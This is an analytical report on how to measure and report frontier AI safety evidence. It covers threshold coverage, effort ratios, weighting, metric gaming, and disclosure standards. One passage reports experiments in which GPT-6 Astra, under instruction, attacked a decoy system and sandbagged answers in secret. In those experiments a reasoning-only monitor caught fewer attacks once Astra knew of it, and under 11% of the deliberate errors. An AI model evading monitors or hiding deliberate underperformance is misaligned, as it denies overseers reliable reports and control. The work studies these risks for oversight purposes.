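Threshold coverage comes closest to measuring sufficiency, because the case for releasing a model that has crossed a threshold rests on its mitigations.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both released such models. According to OpenAI, its models were approaching the High threshold for biology in June 2025. It began treating models as High in biology later that year, and first treated one as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. GPT-6 Astra then became its first model to reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, which a model can meet by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

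In June 2026, Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having "CB-1" capabilities, which concern known chemical and biological weapons, but judged that it fell short of "CB-2", which concerns novel ones. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, it had not declared that its threshold for automating AI research had been reached, but to comply with its framework, it prepared the sabotage report that METR reviewed.

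| Threshold and model | Published evidence about the mitigation | Did an outsider repeat it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High in biology and chemistry (GPT-6 Astra) | OpenAI graded 99.8% of answers to severe-risk biology prompts as safe | No, but SecureBio ran a different test, in which Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused |
| OpenAI, High in cybersecurity (GPT-5.6 Sol) | OpenAI tried a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, and Sol refused less often than Astra | No, but FAR.AI ran its own attacks and found no universal jailbreaks |
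| OpenAI, Critical in cybersecurity (GPT-6 Astra) | Known jailbreaks and variations on them produced no successful exploits; searches for new ones found some, which OpenAI then addressed | No, but four private firms ran their own attacks and found nothing that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious jailbreak |
| Anthropic, CB-1 (Claude Fable 5, released with Mythos 5) | FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks in 1,500 attacks | An outsider designed and ran this test |
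| Anthropic, AI research, not declared reached (Claude Opus 4.6) | Anthropic published its sabotage report with some passages redacted | METR reviewed the argument |

The table has four thresholds, leaving aside the undeclared one. Somebody has published a test of the mitigation for each, so coverage is 100% by the loosest standard. If only tests that outsiders published themselves count, coverage is three out of four. FAR.AI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 included biological and cyber threats, but nobody in the table has independently published a test of Astra's cyber safeguards. If the standard is that an outsider repeated the developer's own test, coverage is zero.

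The middle standard is the most useful. Repeating a developer's test catches mistakes and dishonesty, but a different test can also reveal what the developer didn't think to try. In biology, Astra scored 99.8% on OpenAI's test and 82.9% on SecureBio's, where GPT-5.6 Sol scored 66.2%. OpenAI's result alone would suggest there was almost nothing left to improve, but SecureBio's leaves plenty of room. The results don't contradict each other, because the requests and grading rules were different, and SecureBio may have wanted refusals in cases where OpenAI's policy allows an answer.

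The evidence from the four private firms is harder to classify. The firms had better access than an ordinary attacker, including feedback on which layer of protection had blocked an attempt, so their failure to find a serious jailbreak is meaningful. But readers have only OpenAI's account of the result, and OpenAI doesn't name the firms in the card. It also set the criteria for severity and has long-standing business relationships with the firms.

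A published test can also show that a mitigation doesn't work. OpenAI's protections against unauthorised cyberattacks by Astra include a monitor that reads the model's written reasoning and its actions. In one experiment, OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy system. A monitor that saw the full record caught every successful attack. A monitor that saw only the written reasoning also caught every one at first, but it caught substantially fewer after OpenAI told Astra about the monitor.

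OpenAI also told Astra to answer weapons-knowledge questions badly and hide that it was doing so. The reasoning-only monitor caught fewer than 11% of the deliberately wrong answers, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag in secret. UK AISI found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring, but did not test whether Astra actually evaded any.

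An analyst who gives OpenAI a single mark for the Critical threshold would miss all of this. The two dangers need separate rows, and each row should record the test's result as well as whether a test exists. By that stricter standard, the evidence for protection against misuse is fairly good, while the evidence on monitoring is mixed.

Limits on access are harder to score. OpenAI planned to limit Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities to a group of testers at first. This probably reduces misuse, but jailbreak tests don't measure how well OpenAI chooses the testers or protects their accounts.

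Outside tests of capability don't belong in T_E. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*, a commentary on that model's system card, UK AISI found Opus 5 broadly similar to Mythos 5 at hacking, though modestly worse. That finding helps establish how strong the model's protections need to be, but it doesn't show whether they are that strong.

The denominator also has a weakness, because developers decide when a model has crossed a threshold. Astra scored 0.528 on a test of predicting how well altered virus shells would assemble, below the provisional cut-off of 0.600 that OpenAI had set for its Critical biology threshold. The model fell short by wider margins on three other tests, so OpenAI's conclusion that it had not crossed the threshold looks reasonable. But OpenAI says the cut-offs for those three were difficult to set, and it based them partly on a survey of 14 experts. If a developer chose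 more demanding cut-offs, its models would cross fewer thresholds and it would need to provide less safety evidence.

A company can also raise its coverage without new tests by deleting a threshold. If it has evidence for three of the four thresholds its models have crossed, coverage is 75%. Removing the fourth from its framework raises coverage to 100%. Since companies revise their thresholds, the analyst should use the list from the start of the period throughout and show later additions separately.

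### Effort is not evidence

A target for spending is easier to set than one for evidence, and several people have proposed one. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and co-authors called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. If the rest went to capability, the effort ratio could be no higher than 2. In 2023, OpenAI pledged to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent AI over four years.

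*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) includes both commitments in an economic model of a company that divides its compute between capability research, safety research and customers. In the model's starting scenario, the shares are 50%, 5% and 45%, so the effort ratio is 10. If the company applied the one-third target to its research compute and left customers' share alone, safety research would get 18.3% of the total, 3.7 times its original share.

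The 50-to-5 split is an assumption, and real figures are scarce. Gan cites one leading company's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. That figure combines safety research, capability research and all other internal work, so it doesn't provide a ratio. If safety research made up 5% of total compute spending, the other 68 points would give a ratio of up to 13.6, but if it made up 15%, the ratio would be below 4.

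Better accounts wouldn't solve the main problem, which is that effort measures what goes into safety work rather than what the work achieves. A company that spent a third of its budget on a new safeguard that failed would have a better effort ratio than one that made its product safer with a cheap method.

Gan's model assumes that safety compute builds up knowledge, which lowers the risk at every later date. Under that assumption, moving compute from customers to safety research early on cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% in one scenario and from 25% to 14% in another. Gan describes these numbers as conditional on judgments about risk, not as estimates of the real chance of catastrophe. The model can show how a company might best use safety compute if that compute works as assumed, but only test results can show whether it does.

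The timing of the effort also matters in the model, because knowledge that a company gains early protects it for longer. Two companies with the same total effort can therefore face different risks. Extra safety compute also achieves less if much of the safety progress would happen without it, and an effort ratio doesn't account for either effect.

The ratio also depends on how work is classified, and legitimate safety research can also make models more capable. Suppose the company in Gan's scenario uses 5% of its compute to train models to follow instructions more reliably. If it reclassifies this work from capabilities to safety, the ratio falls from 10 (50 to 5) to 4.5 (45 to 10), even though the work is the same. Counts of papers have the same weakness, because a paper labeled as safety research may not contribute to safety.

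A ratio can also stay steady while the underlying amounts grow rapidly. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so a constant 5% share provides twice as much computing after half a year, while the ratio stays at 10. Whether the larger amount is enough depends on how much harder safety has become in the meantime.

Better testing methods can also produce more evidence with less effort. OpenAI estimates that one part of its automated search for jailbreaks in Astra used the equivalent of 200,000 GPU-hours on an A100, an older Nvidia chip. It adds that better attack methods now let it test more effectively with the same compute. Next year's search could therefore use half as many hours and be more thorough. The number of hours is not much use unless it is reported with what the search found.

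Effort ratios are still worth tracking as an early warning, because a company that cuts its safety staff this year will probably publish less safety evidence next year. They also suit proposals about effort itself, such as the AI Futures Project's call for minimum shares of compute to go to customers and to transparent safety research.

### Weights and samples

Each of the four measures discards information, and combining them into one score discards more. Ulurmak and Kurban's audit of ten models shows what can go wrong. They gave each model a capability score and six safety scores, all from 0 to 1, where higher is better. Four of the safety scores cover behaviour (resistance to a single attack, resistance to 100 attempts, sycophancy and privacy) and two cover governance (transparency and auditability).

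The next table shows the capability score divided by different safety scores for two of the models. A lower ratio looks better. These are ratios of test scores, not amounts of evidence, but both kinds of ratio have the same problem with weights.

| Safety measure in the denominator | Claude Opus 4.5 | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Resistance to a single attack | 0.96 | 1.06 |
| Resistance to 100 attempts | 2.46 | 1.71 |
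| Average of the four behaviour scores | 1.22 | 1.34 |
| Average of the two governance scores | 1.09 | 1.78 |
| Average of all six scores | 1.17 | 1.46 |

Claude Opus 4.5 looks better in four of the five rows, but Llama 4 looks much better to someone worried about persistent attackers. How much weight persistent attackers deserve depends on who is using the model and what an attacker could gain, and no calculation can determine it.

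Small changes in weights can also reverse a ranking. When each of the four behaviour scores counts for 25%, Google's Gemini 3 averages 0.695 and Llama 4 averages 0.665. Llama 4 would rank higher if resistance to 100 attempts counted for more than about 36% and the other three scores shared the rest equally.

The main reason to keep governance separate is that it measures something other than a model's behavior. Ulurmak and Kurban treat it as a form of assurance, meaning that good documentation and auditor access make claims about a model easier to check but don't make the model harder to jailbreak. A regulator may need both kinds of information, while a hospital choosing between two models may care mostly about how they behave.

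Combining governance scores with behavioral scores can mislead readers. The four closed models in the audit lead the six open-weight ones by 0.16 on the average of all six scores. The two governance scores, which measure what developers disclose, have a third of the weight but account for more than half of that lead. Someone who saw only the combined score would naturally overestimate how much more safely the closed models behave.

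The audit is weak evidence about these ten models. Ulurmak and Kurban mark 13 of the 70 scores as estimates, but list 27 as estimated in their separate table of sources. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 have a directly reported figure for 100 attempts, so Llama 4's advantage there rests on an indirect value. Ulurmak and Kurban present the audit as an illustration and warn against using it as a ranking. A reader who sees only the averaged scores can't tell which were measured and which were estimated.

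Changes in the sample of models can move a combined figure just as far, even when the companies stay the same. In Reuel and colleagues' data, Google's reports average 1.30 for detail and Mistral's average 0.32. If each company releases one model in a quarter, the combined average is 0.81. If Google then releases one model and Mistral three in the next quarter, the average falls 30% to 0.57, although neither company's reports have become less detailed. An analyst can prevent this by giving each company equal weight.

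### How a developer could improve its ratio

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. If customers or regulators began to judge companies by a capability-to-safety ratio, companies would have several cheap ways to improve it:

- Publish easy tests. A study that Ulurmak and Kurban cite found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks, so there are plenty to choose from.
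- Split one test into many results. A single set of harmful requests in ten categories could become ten safety results.
- Publish less about capability. The count ratio improves whenever N_C falls, so a company could halve it by withholding half of its capability results.
- Choose a weak attacker. In Ulurmak and Kurban's audit, GPT-5.3, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 all score about 0.95 for resisting a single attack, but between 0.35 and 0.40 for resisting 100 attempts. A company could truthfully publish only the first number.

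Some good decisions would also make the count ratio worse. OpenAI has dropped two prompt-injection tests from its system cards because recent models had saturated them. It has also replaced some older safety tests with harder ones, built from conversations that its existing models handled badly. Both changes make the evidence more informative, but dropping tests lowers the number of safety results and using harder tests lowers the scores. If a company with 40 capability results replaced five easy safety tests with two good ones, its ratio would rise from 8 to 20.

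Detailed reporting removes some of these opportunities. OpenAI tested Astra against attackers who adapt to its answers and plotted the results by number of attempts. The model passes at a given number only if it resists every attempt. The plot shows how protection weakens as attackers make more attempts, which a single success rate would not show.

To detect gaming, an analyst needs a safety measure that the developer didn't choose and that isn't part of the ratio. Ulurmak and Kurban make a similar point about benchmarks in general, that showing a score has drifted from what it represents requires measuring that thing independently. If a developer's own refusal scores climb for three years while scores on an outsider's unpublished test stay flat, gaming is a plausible explanation, but the outside test may instead be noisy or cover different requests.

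Results from outsiders are biased too, because a researcher who fails to break a safeguard may have nothing to publish. Developers have an incentive to show that their safeguards hold, and may not mention attacks they never tried. Adding the two sources together won't necessarily cancel these biases, so the analyst should count them separately.

### Whether to publish a headline figure

These problems make a strong case for publishing the measures separately, but doing so has a drawback. A legislator or journalist who gets seven numbers will probably rely on somebody else's summary, and the most convenient one may come from the company. Astra is more resistant to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, but it is harder to monitor and refuses harmless biology questions slightly more often. OpenAI reports all three findings, but an advertisement could mention only the first. An analyst can prevent this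 kind of selection by fixing a formula before seeing the results.

Reporting the measures separately doesn't avoid weighting either, because anyone who uses them to decide that a model is safe enough has weighed them somehow, perhaps without noticing. A published formula at least lets other people see the weights and argue about them. Ulurmak and Kurban don't rule out combining scores, but they ask for weights that suit the decision at hand.

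A headline figure is justified when it has one clear meaning. Threshold coverage can meet that standard, for example as the number of crossed thresholds for which an outsider has published a test of the mitigation. It doesn't require anyone to weigh unlike measures against each other, such as privacy scores and jailbreak results. An average of behaviour, governance and spending has no single clear meaning, and a good score in one part can hide a complete absence of evidence in another.

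If one headline figure has to cover several risks, reporting the lowest result is safer than reporting the average. Suppose a company has outside evidence for all of its biological thresholds and none of its cyber thresholds. The average of 50% sounds like partial protection everywhere, while the lowest result, zero, draws attention to the missing cyber tests.

The headline figure should also show its numerator and denominator. "Three of four thresholds" equals "75%", but it shows how few cases there are and prompts the reader to ask about the fourth.

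## What public reports would have to contain

Analysts can use only the information that developers publish. To calculate threshold coverage, for instance, they need to know which model a test covered, which threat it addressed and who ran it, but a system card may omit any of these. The table lists the minimum that a report on one safety test would have to contain.

| Field | What an analyst can't work out without it |
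|---|---|
| Exact model version, with dates of first internal use and release | How late the safety evidence was |
| Score on a shared capability index | Capability growth, and so any ratio |
| Threat tested | Which risks or thresholds the evidence covers |
| Elicitation effort | How much of a change in score came from the model |
| Results before and after mitigation | How much difference the mitigation makes |
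| Sample size and uncertainty | Whether two results differ by more than chance |
| Result that would have changed the decision | Whether the test could have counted against release |
| Evaluator's identity, access and time | Third-party coverage, and what the test could have caught |
| Conditions under which the result expires | How much of the published evidence still counts |

One proposal, the STREAM reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, covers most of this record. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) sets out 28 criteria, developed after consultation with 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. A report gets half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum and a full point for meeting its stricter version. Only information in the report itself counts, so readers don't have to search other documents. The criteria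 don't cover the date of first internal use, a shared capability score or the access that outside evaluators had, and they cover expiry only indirectly. Other proposals cover some of these.

### The model and the threat

Release dates can hide a delay in publishing safety results. Suppose employees start using a model on 1 March, and the company publishes its safety results with the public release on 1 June. The results are on time for the release but 92 days late if measured from first use. The date of first use matters because a model can do harm before release, as in the Hugging Face break-in.

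STREAM asks developers to report whether they tested the version they released and, if they tested an earlier one, to estimate how far the two differ in capability. An exact name also helps the analyst find the right capability score, because different sources may list one model as "gpt-4", "gpt-4-0613" or "OpenAI GPT-4". *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes software that matches such names and gathers results from leaderboards, developers and outside testers into one record. Without such matching, an analyst could easily pair one version's safety result with another version's capability score.

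The description of the threat also has to include the test's format. OpenAI reported that o3 scored 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to solve problems in laboratory protocols, the same as the older o1. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, note that OpenAI used a format with one right answer per question. In the harder format that the test's designers recommend, which requires a model to pick out every right answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 35%. An analyst would find no improvement in the first pair of scores and a nine-point rise in the second. OpenAI did state which format it had used, but it could not have mentioned the designers' recommendation because they published it after OpenAI's report.

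STREAM also calls for reports to describe what kind of attacker the developer has in mind, how that attacker would cause harm, and what a typical test question looks like. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons but gave no example, so readers couldn't tell whether the questions required facts or plans, which are very different kinds of help.

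### Effort and sample size

To meet STREAM's elicitation criterion in full, a developer has to describe its prompts, tools and scaffolding, and state limits such as the maximum length of an answer. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of an invented model that scores 47.3% under standard conditions and 63.7% with extra scaffolding, higher limits and the best of five attempts. If a developer used the first method last year and the second this year, an analyst who didn't know about the change would report a 16-point gain for a model that hadn't improved.

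Few published results include all the basic settings needed to rerun a test. Reuel and colleagues examined about 102,000 results for their Evaluation Cards, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, most of them capability tests. They grouped the results by model, benchmark and scoring rule, and 96.5% of the groups lacked at least one of these settings. The limit on answer length was missing from 95.6%. For tests of AI agents, no group included both the testing plan and the limits on the agent's run. On 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both developers and outsiders had reported, developers gave none of the basic settings, while outsiders gave 16.6%.

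In the same audit, the median benchmark had only 10.7% of the documentation that Evaluation Cards check for. This figure needs more caution because it partly measures how much the software could collect. The software found a matching description for just 211 of the 635 benchmarks, so the median benchmark is probably one for which it found none, even though a good description may exist elsewhere.

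A difference between scores is weaker evidence when the sample is small. If a model would answer 60% of all possible questions of a certain kind correctly, its score on a random 33 of them could easily fall anywhere from 43% to 77%. A ten-point rise on a test as short as Anthropic's could therefore be due to chance. STREAM calls for reporting the number of questions, the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty such as a confidence interval.

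Agents need a more detailed record, because a run can end before anything goes wrong. Suppose testers run an agent 100 times. It breaks out of its permitted limits within the first 20 steps in 10 runs, and another 60 runs stop at step 20 when their budget runs out. The remaining 30 continue to step 40, and the agent breaks out in 6 of them. The raw failure rate is 16%, which counts the stopped runs as safe. But 90% of runs were safe through step 20, and 80% of those that continued stayed safe through step 40, so the chance of staying safe for all 40 steps is about 72% and the failure rate is about 28%. This assumes that the stopped runs would have failed at the same rate as those that continued.

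An analyst can make that correction only if the report shows when and why each run stopped. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) proposes one record per attempt for this purpose, with links to the raw logs. None of the evaluations and incident reports audited for the paper contained enough information to estimate such risks.

### Before and after mitigation

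FAR.AI argues for publishing results from both before and after mitigation, using four models as an example. The first column shows the models' accuracy on chemistry questions harmless enough for them to answer, as a stand-in for capability before mitigation. The second shows how often they complied with dangerous requests based on those questions.

| Model | Accuracy | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
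| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | below 15% |

GPT-4o is above both of FAR.AI's illustrative thresholds (60% accuracy and 20% compliance), o1 is above only the accuracy threshold, and the other two models are below both. If OpenAI had published only accuracy, its two models would have looked equally dangerous. With only compliance figures from all three companies, o1 would have looked about as safe as Gemini 1.5 Pro, although a successful jailbreak of o1 would give an attacker much better answers. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* therefore treats o1 as safe only if access is controlled and its weights are kept secure, while the two weaker models might be safe even with broader access.

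These models are old, but the same two columns would be useful for any model. The scores need some interpretation, because the version with mitigations can score higher than the version without them, as it did on two chemical and biological tests in OpenAI's report on o1. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that training a model never to refuse may also make it less capable. An analyst who wants to know what an attacker could get should therefore use the higher of the two scores.

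Results after mitigation are harder to compare between companies. There is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or how much stronger they should become as models improve, according to *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the AI policy research organisation GovAI. Until there is one, public reports at least have to state how hard testers tried to defeat the safeguards. STREAM calls for reports to state which mitigations were active, how much time testers spent trying to get past them, and how many questions the model refused.

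### What would have changed the decision

A test can't support a release if the developer would have released the model whatever the score. Under STREAM, a report should therefore state which results would have led to a different conclusion, and whether the developer committed to those criteria in advance, publicly or with a credible outsider.

Public reports would have to state how test results combine, as well as the cut-off for each test. Suppose a developer runs five tests and its model exceeds the cut-off on two of them. The model has crossed the threshold if the rule is "any two" but not if it is "any three", so a developer that chooses the rule afterwards can decide whether its model has crossed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 report gave cut-offs for individual tests, but Reed and colleagues wanted it to explain how the results would combine. They accept that companies may prefer to weigh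 the evidence as a whole, and ask only for an indicative set of results that a company could later revise with an explanation. This seems a fair compromise, because readers could still see when the company had changed its rule.

### Who tested, and for how long the result holds

SecureBio filled in the access and time fields clearly in its report on GPT-5.5. It had access to two pre-release versions from 2 to 9 April 2026, with OpenAI's filter on biological content switched off. SecureBio found that the model scored higher than every human expert on its tests of biological knowledge. Because the filter was off, that result is evidence about the model's capability but not about how well the filter works. Readers can also compare the testing dates with the 20 business days that the EU's code of practice recommends for most evaluations.

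The evaluator's identity matters because different testers often get different results. In the Evaluation Cards data, 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs had a result from only one party. Where several organisations had used the same metric, 94 of 181 sets of scores differed by more than the software's 5% tolerance. Some of these differences come from the test settings, which is another reason to publish those settings.

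The main contribution of *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is its proposal for expiry conditions. Every finding would list the assumptions it depends on and lapse automatically when one of them fails, for example because the company changes the model or the software around it. Suppose a developer has crossed four thresholds and published evidence about the mitigations for three. If two of those three results are about filters the developer has since replaced, they lapse, and threshold coverage is 25% rather than 75%.

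STREAM covers part of this with a question about how much better the model might perform within three to six months as people find new ways to use it, and within 12 to 24 months if its weights are public. Open-weight models pose a further problem because anyone can retrain them and publish the result. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a safety card that applies to one release only. Whoever modifies the model would have to test it again and update or replace the card.

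Their card also records a model's "heritage", the other models that supplied its starting weights, training data or feedback. A small company's model might be trained on answers from a larger company's model and pick up that model's refusal habits, including their weaknesses. An analyst who knew this would not treat the two models' safety results as independent. But the card is a poor source for a capability-to-safety ratio, because it makes numerical safety benchmarks optional and leaves out capability scores unrelated to safety.

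### Three reports on the same test

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to the reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed available in spring 2025. All three reports included some version of the Virology Capabilities Test, so they can be compared.

| Field | o3 | Claude Opus 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled confidence interval | blank | blank | given |
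| Human experts' score | given | given | blank |
| Example question | blank | blank | blank |
| Full details of elicitation | blank | blank | blank |
| Concrete results that would have changed the conclusion | blank | blank | blank |

The fields in the first two rows would be easy to fill in, since at least one company had already done so for each. Together, the three reports met 16 of 23 criteria at least in part across all their chemical and biological tests, although no report met more than 11 on a single test. The Gemini 2.5 Pro report met at most 5 of 19.

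Google's report left out human experts' scores and compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not how good it was. Reed and colleagues added the experts' scores from other publications. Gemini did better than the experts on three of the six tests and matched them within the margin of error on the other three. The comparison is a little unfair to the experts, who took the virology test in its harder format.

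These three reports can't represent the whole industry, and later ones have filled some of the gaps. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, for instance, gives cut-offs for its Critical biology threshold, though it doesn't name the private firms that tested its cyber safeguards.

### What the law makes public

Under European law, much of this information goes to other companies and regulators rather than the public. Since August 2025, as Chae and colleagues explain, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build on them. A form in the code of practice covers training data, capabilities, limitations and intended uses. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk, which the act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. For models with systemic risk, the code also calls for a detailed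 safety report to the EU's AI Office. Companies that sign the code have to publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risk.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to publish more. Its strictest duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenues above $500 million. They must publish their procedures for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The act as passed in 2025 also requires them to publish a report with each new frontier model, summarising their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. They send summaries of the risks from internal use to the state's Office of Emergency Services instead of publishing them. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, similarly requires developers to publish safety protocols and report incidents to the state.

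A summary under SB 53 can be truthful and still omit the sample size, the elicitation effort and the results before mitigation. An analyst could use it to count the risks a company had assessed, but often couldn't judge how strong the evidence was. The law also excludes most open-weight models, because it covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and few models of any kind are known to have passed that threshold.

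Voluntary reporting hasn't filled that gap. Chae and colleagues examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. Almost all had a model card, and 75% had some safety-specific content, but a model's download count barely predicted how much governance content its card had. Their more detailed counts probably overstate what the cards cover. They counted 256 models as having cards that mention chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, but the keywords for that category include any word beginning with "capabilit", so a card would count even if it only advertised the model's "capabilities".

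### Objections to fuller reports

The most serious objection to detailed reports is that they could help an attacker. A sample question might reveal a step in making a weapon, and a full account of a jailbreak would show readers how to repeat it. STREAM lets developers black out the dangerous parts. A developer can also give the details to an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and still get credit if that body confirms in the report that it has seen them. This works well for yes-or-no fields, such as whether the testers followed good practice, but less well for numbers. If an institute confirms that elicitation was thorough in two successive years, readers still can't calculate how much of a change in the score came from better elicitation.

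Developers also have trade secrets to protect, including elicitation methods that make their products better. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose confidential audits. Auditors would see private information under strict conditions and publish a summary or redacted report, while the company's board, its executives and in some cases regulators would get the full version. Financial auditors already work similarly. The public report would state one of four levels of assurance, with higher levels meaning that auditors saw more and took less on trust.

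Only the top level would rule out serious deception by the company, and Brundage and colleagues say neither of the top two is feasible yet. They recommend the first level, the best of current practice, for frontier AI in general, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. A redacted report backed by a first-level audit therefore still depends heavily on what the company told the auditor. Auditors may also go easy on a company that pays them, so Brundage and colleagues call for disclosure of financial ties and for other ways of funding the work. Several of the proposal's authors work for organisations that test AI systems and could gain from more auditing, although this doesn't weaken the comparison with finance.

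The third objection is cost, which matters most to small developers. McCaslin and colleagues say that a few sentences are enough for many criteria, and they provide a three-page template. That is plausible for facts the developer already has, such as the number of questions, but comparisons with human experts can be expensive. In one of STREAM's invented examples, 15 experts have up to eight hours each at $200 an hour, so their basic pay alone could reach $24,000. STREAM doesn't require such a comparison. Developers without one may explain why, and a small company can instead show that its model scores below a well-studied frontier model.

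Evaluation Cards reduce the work further by collecting information that developers and testers have already published. Developers would still have to record their settings, because software can't collect a number that nobody wrote down. Chae and colleagues add that disclosure rules often fail with consumers, who don't read the documents, but that most readers of model cards are technical people who can use them. They also concede that a long form can make the useful items hard to find, which is a good argument for limiting the compulsory record to about nine fields.

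A developer could also fill in every field and tell readers very little. STREAM includes specific questions to prevent this, such as whether anyone independently checked the answer key, but it grades only the reporting, not the test itself. Evaluation Cards have no grades or rankings and only show which fields are empty. This gives companies less reason either to game the form or to complete it.

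Surprise checks would make false or empty entries riskier. Suppose a developer publishes 20 records, five of them misreported. An auditor who reruns the tests behind four randomly chosen records has a 72% chance of picking at least one of the five. The chance can be zero if the developer chooses which four to rerun.
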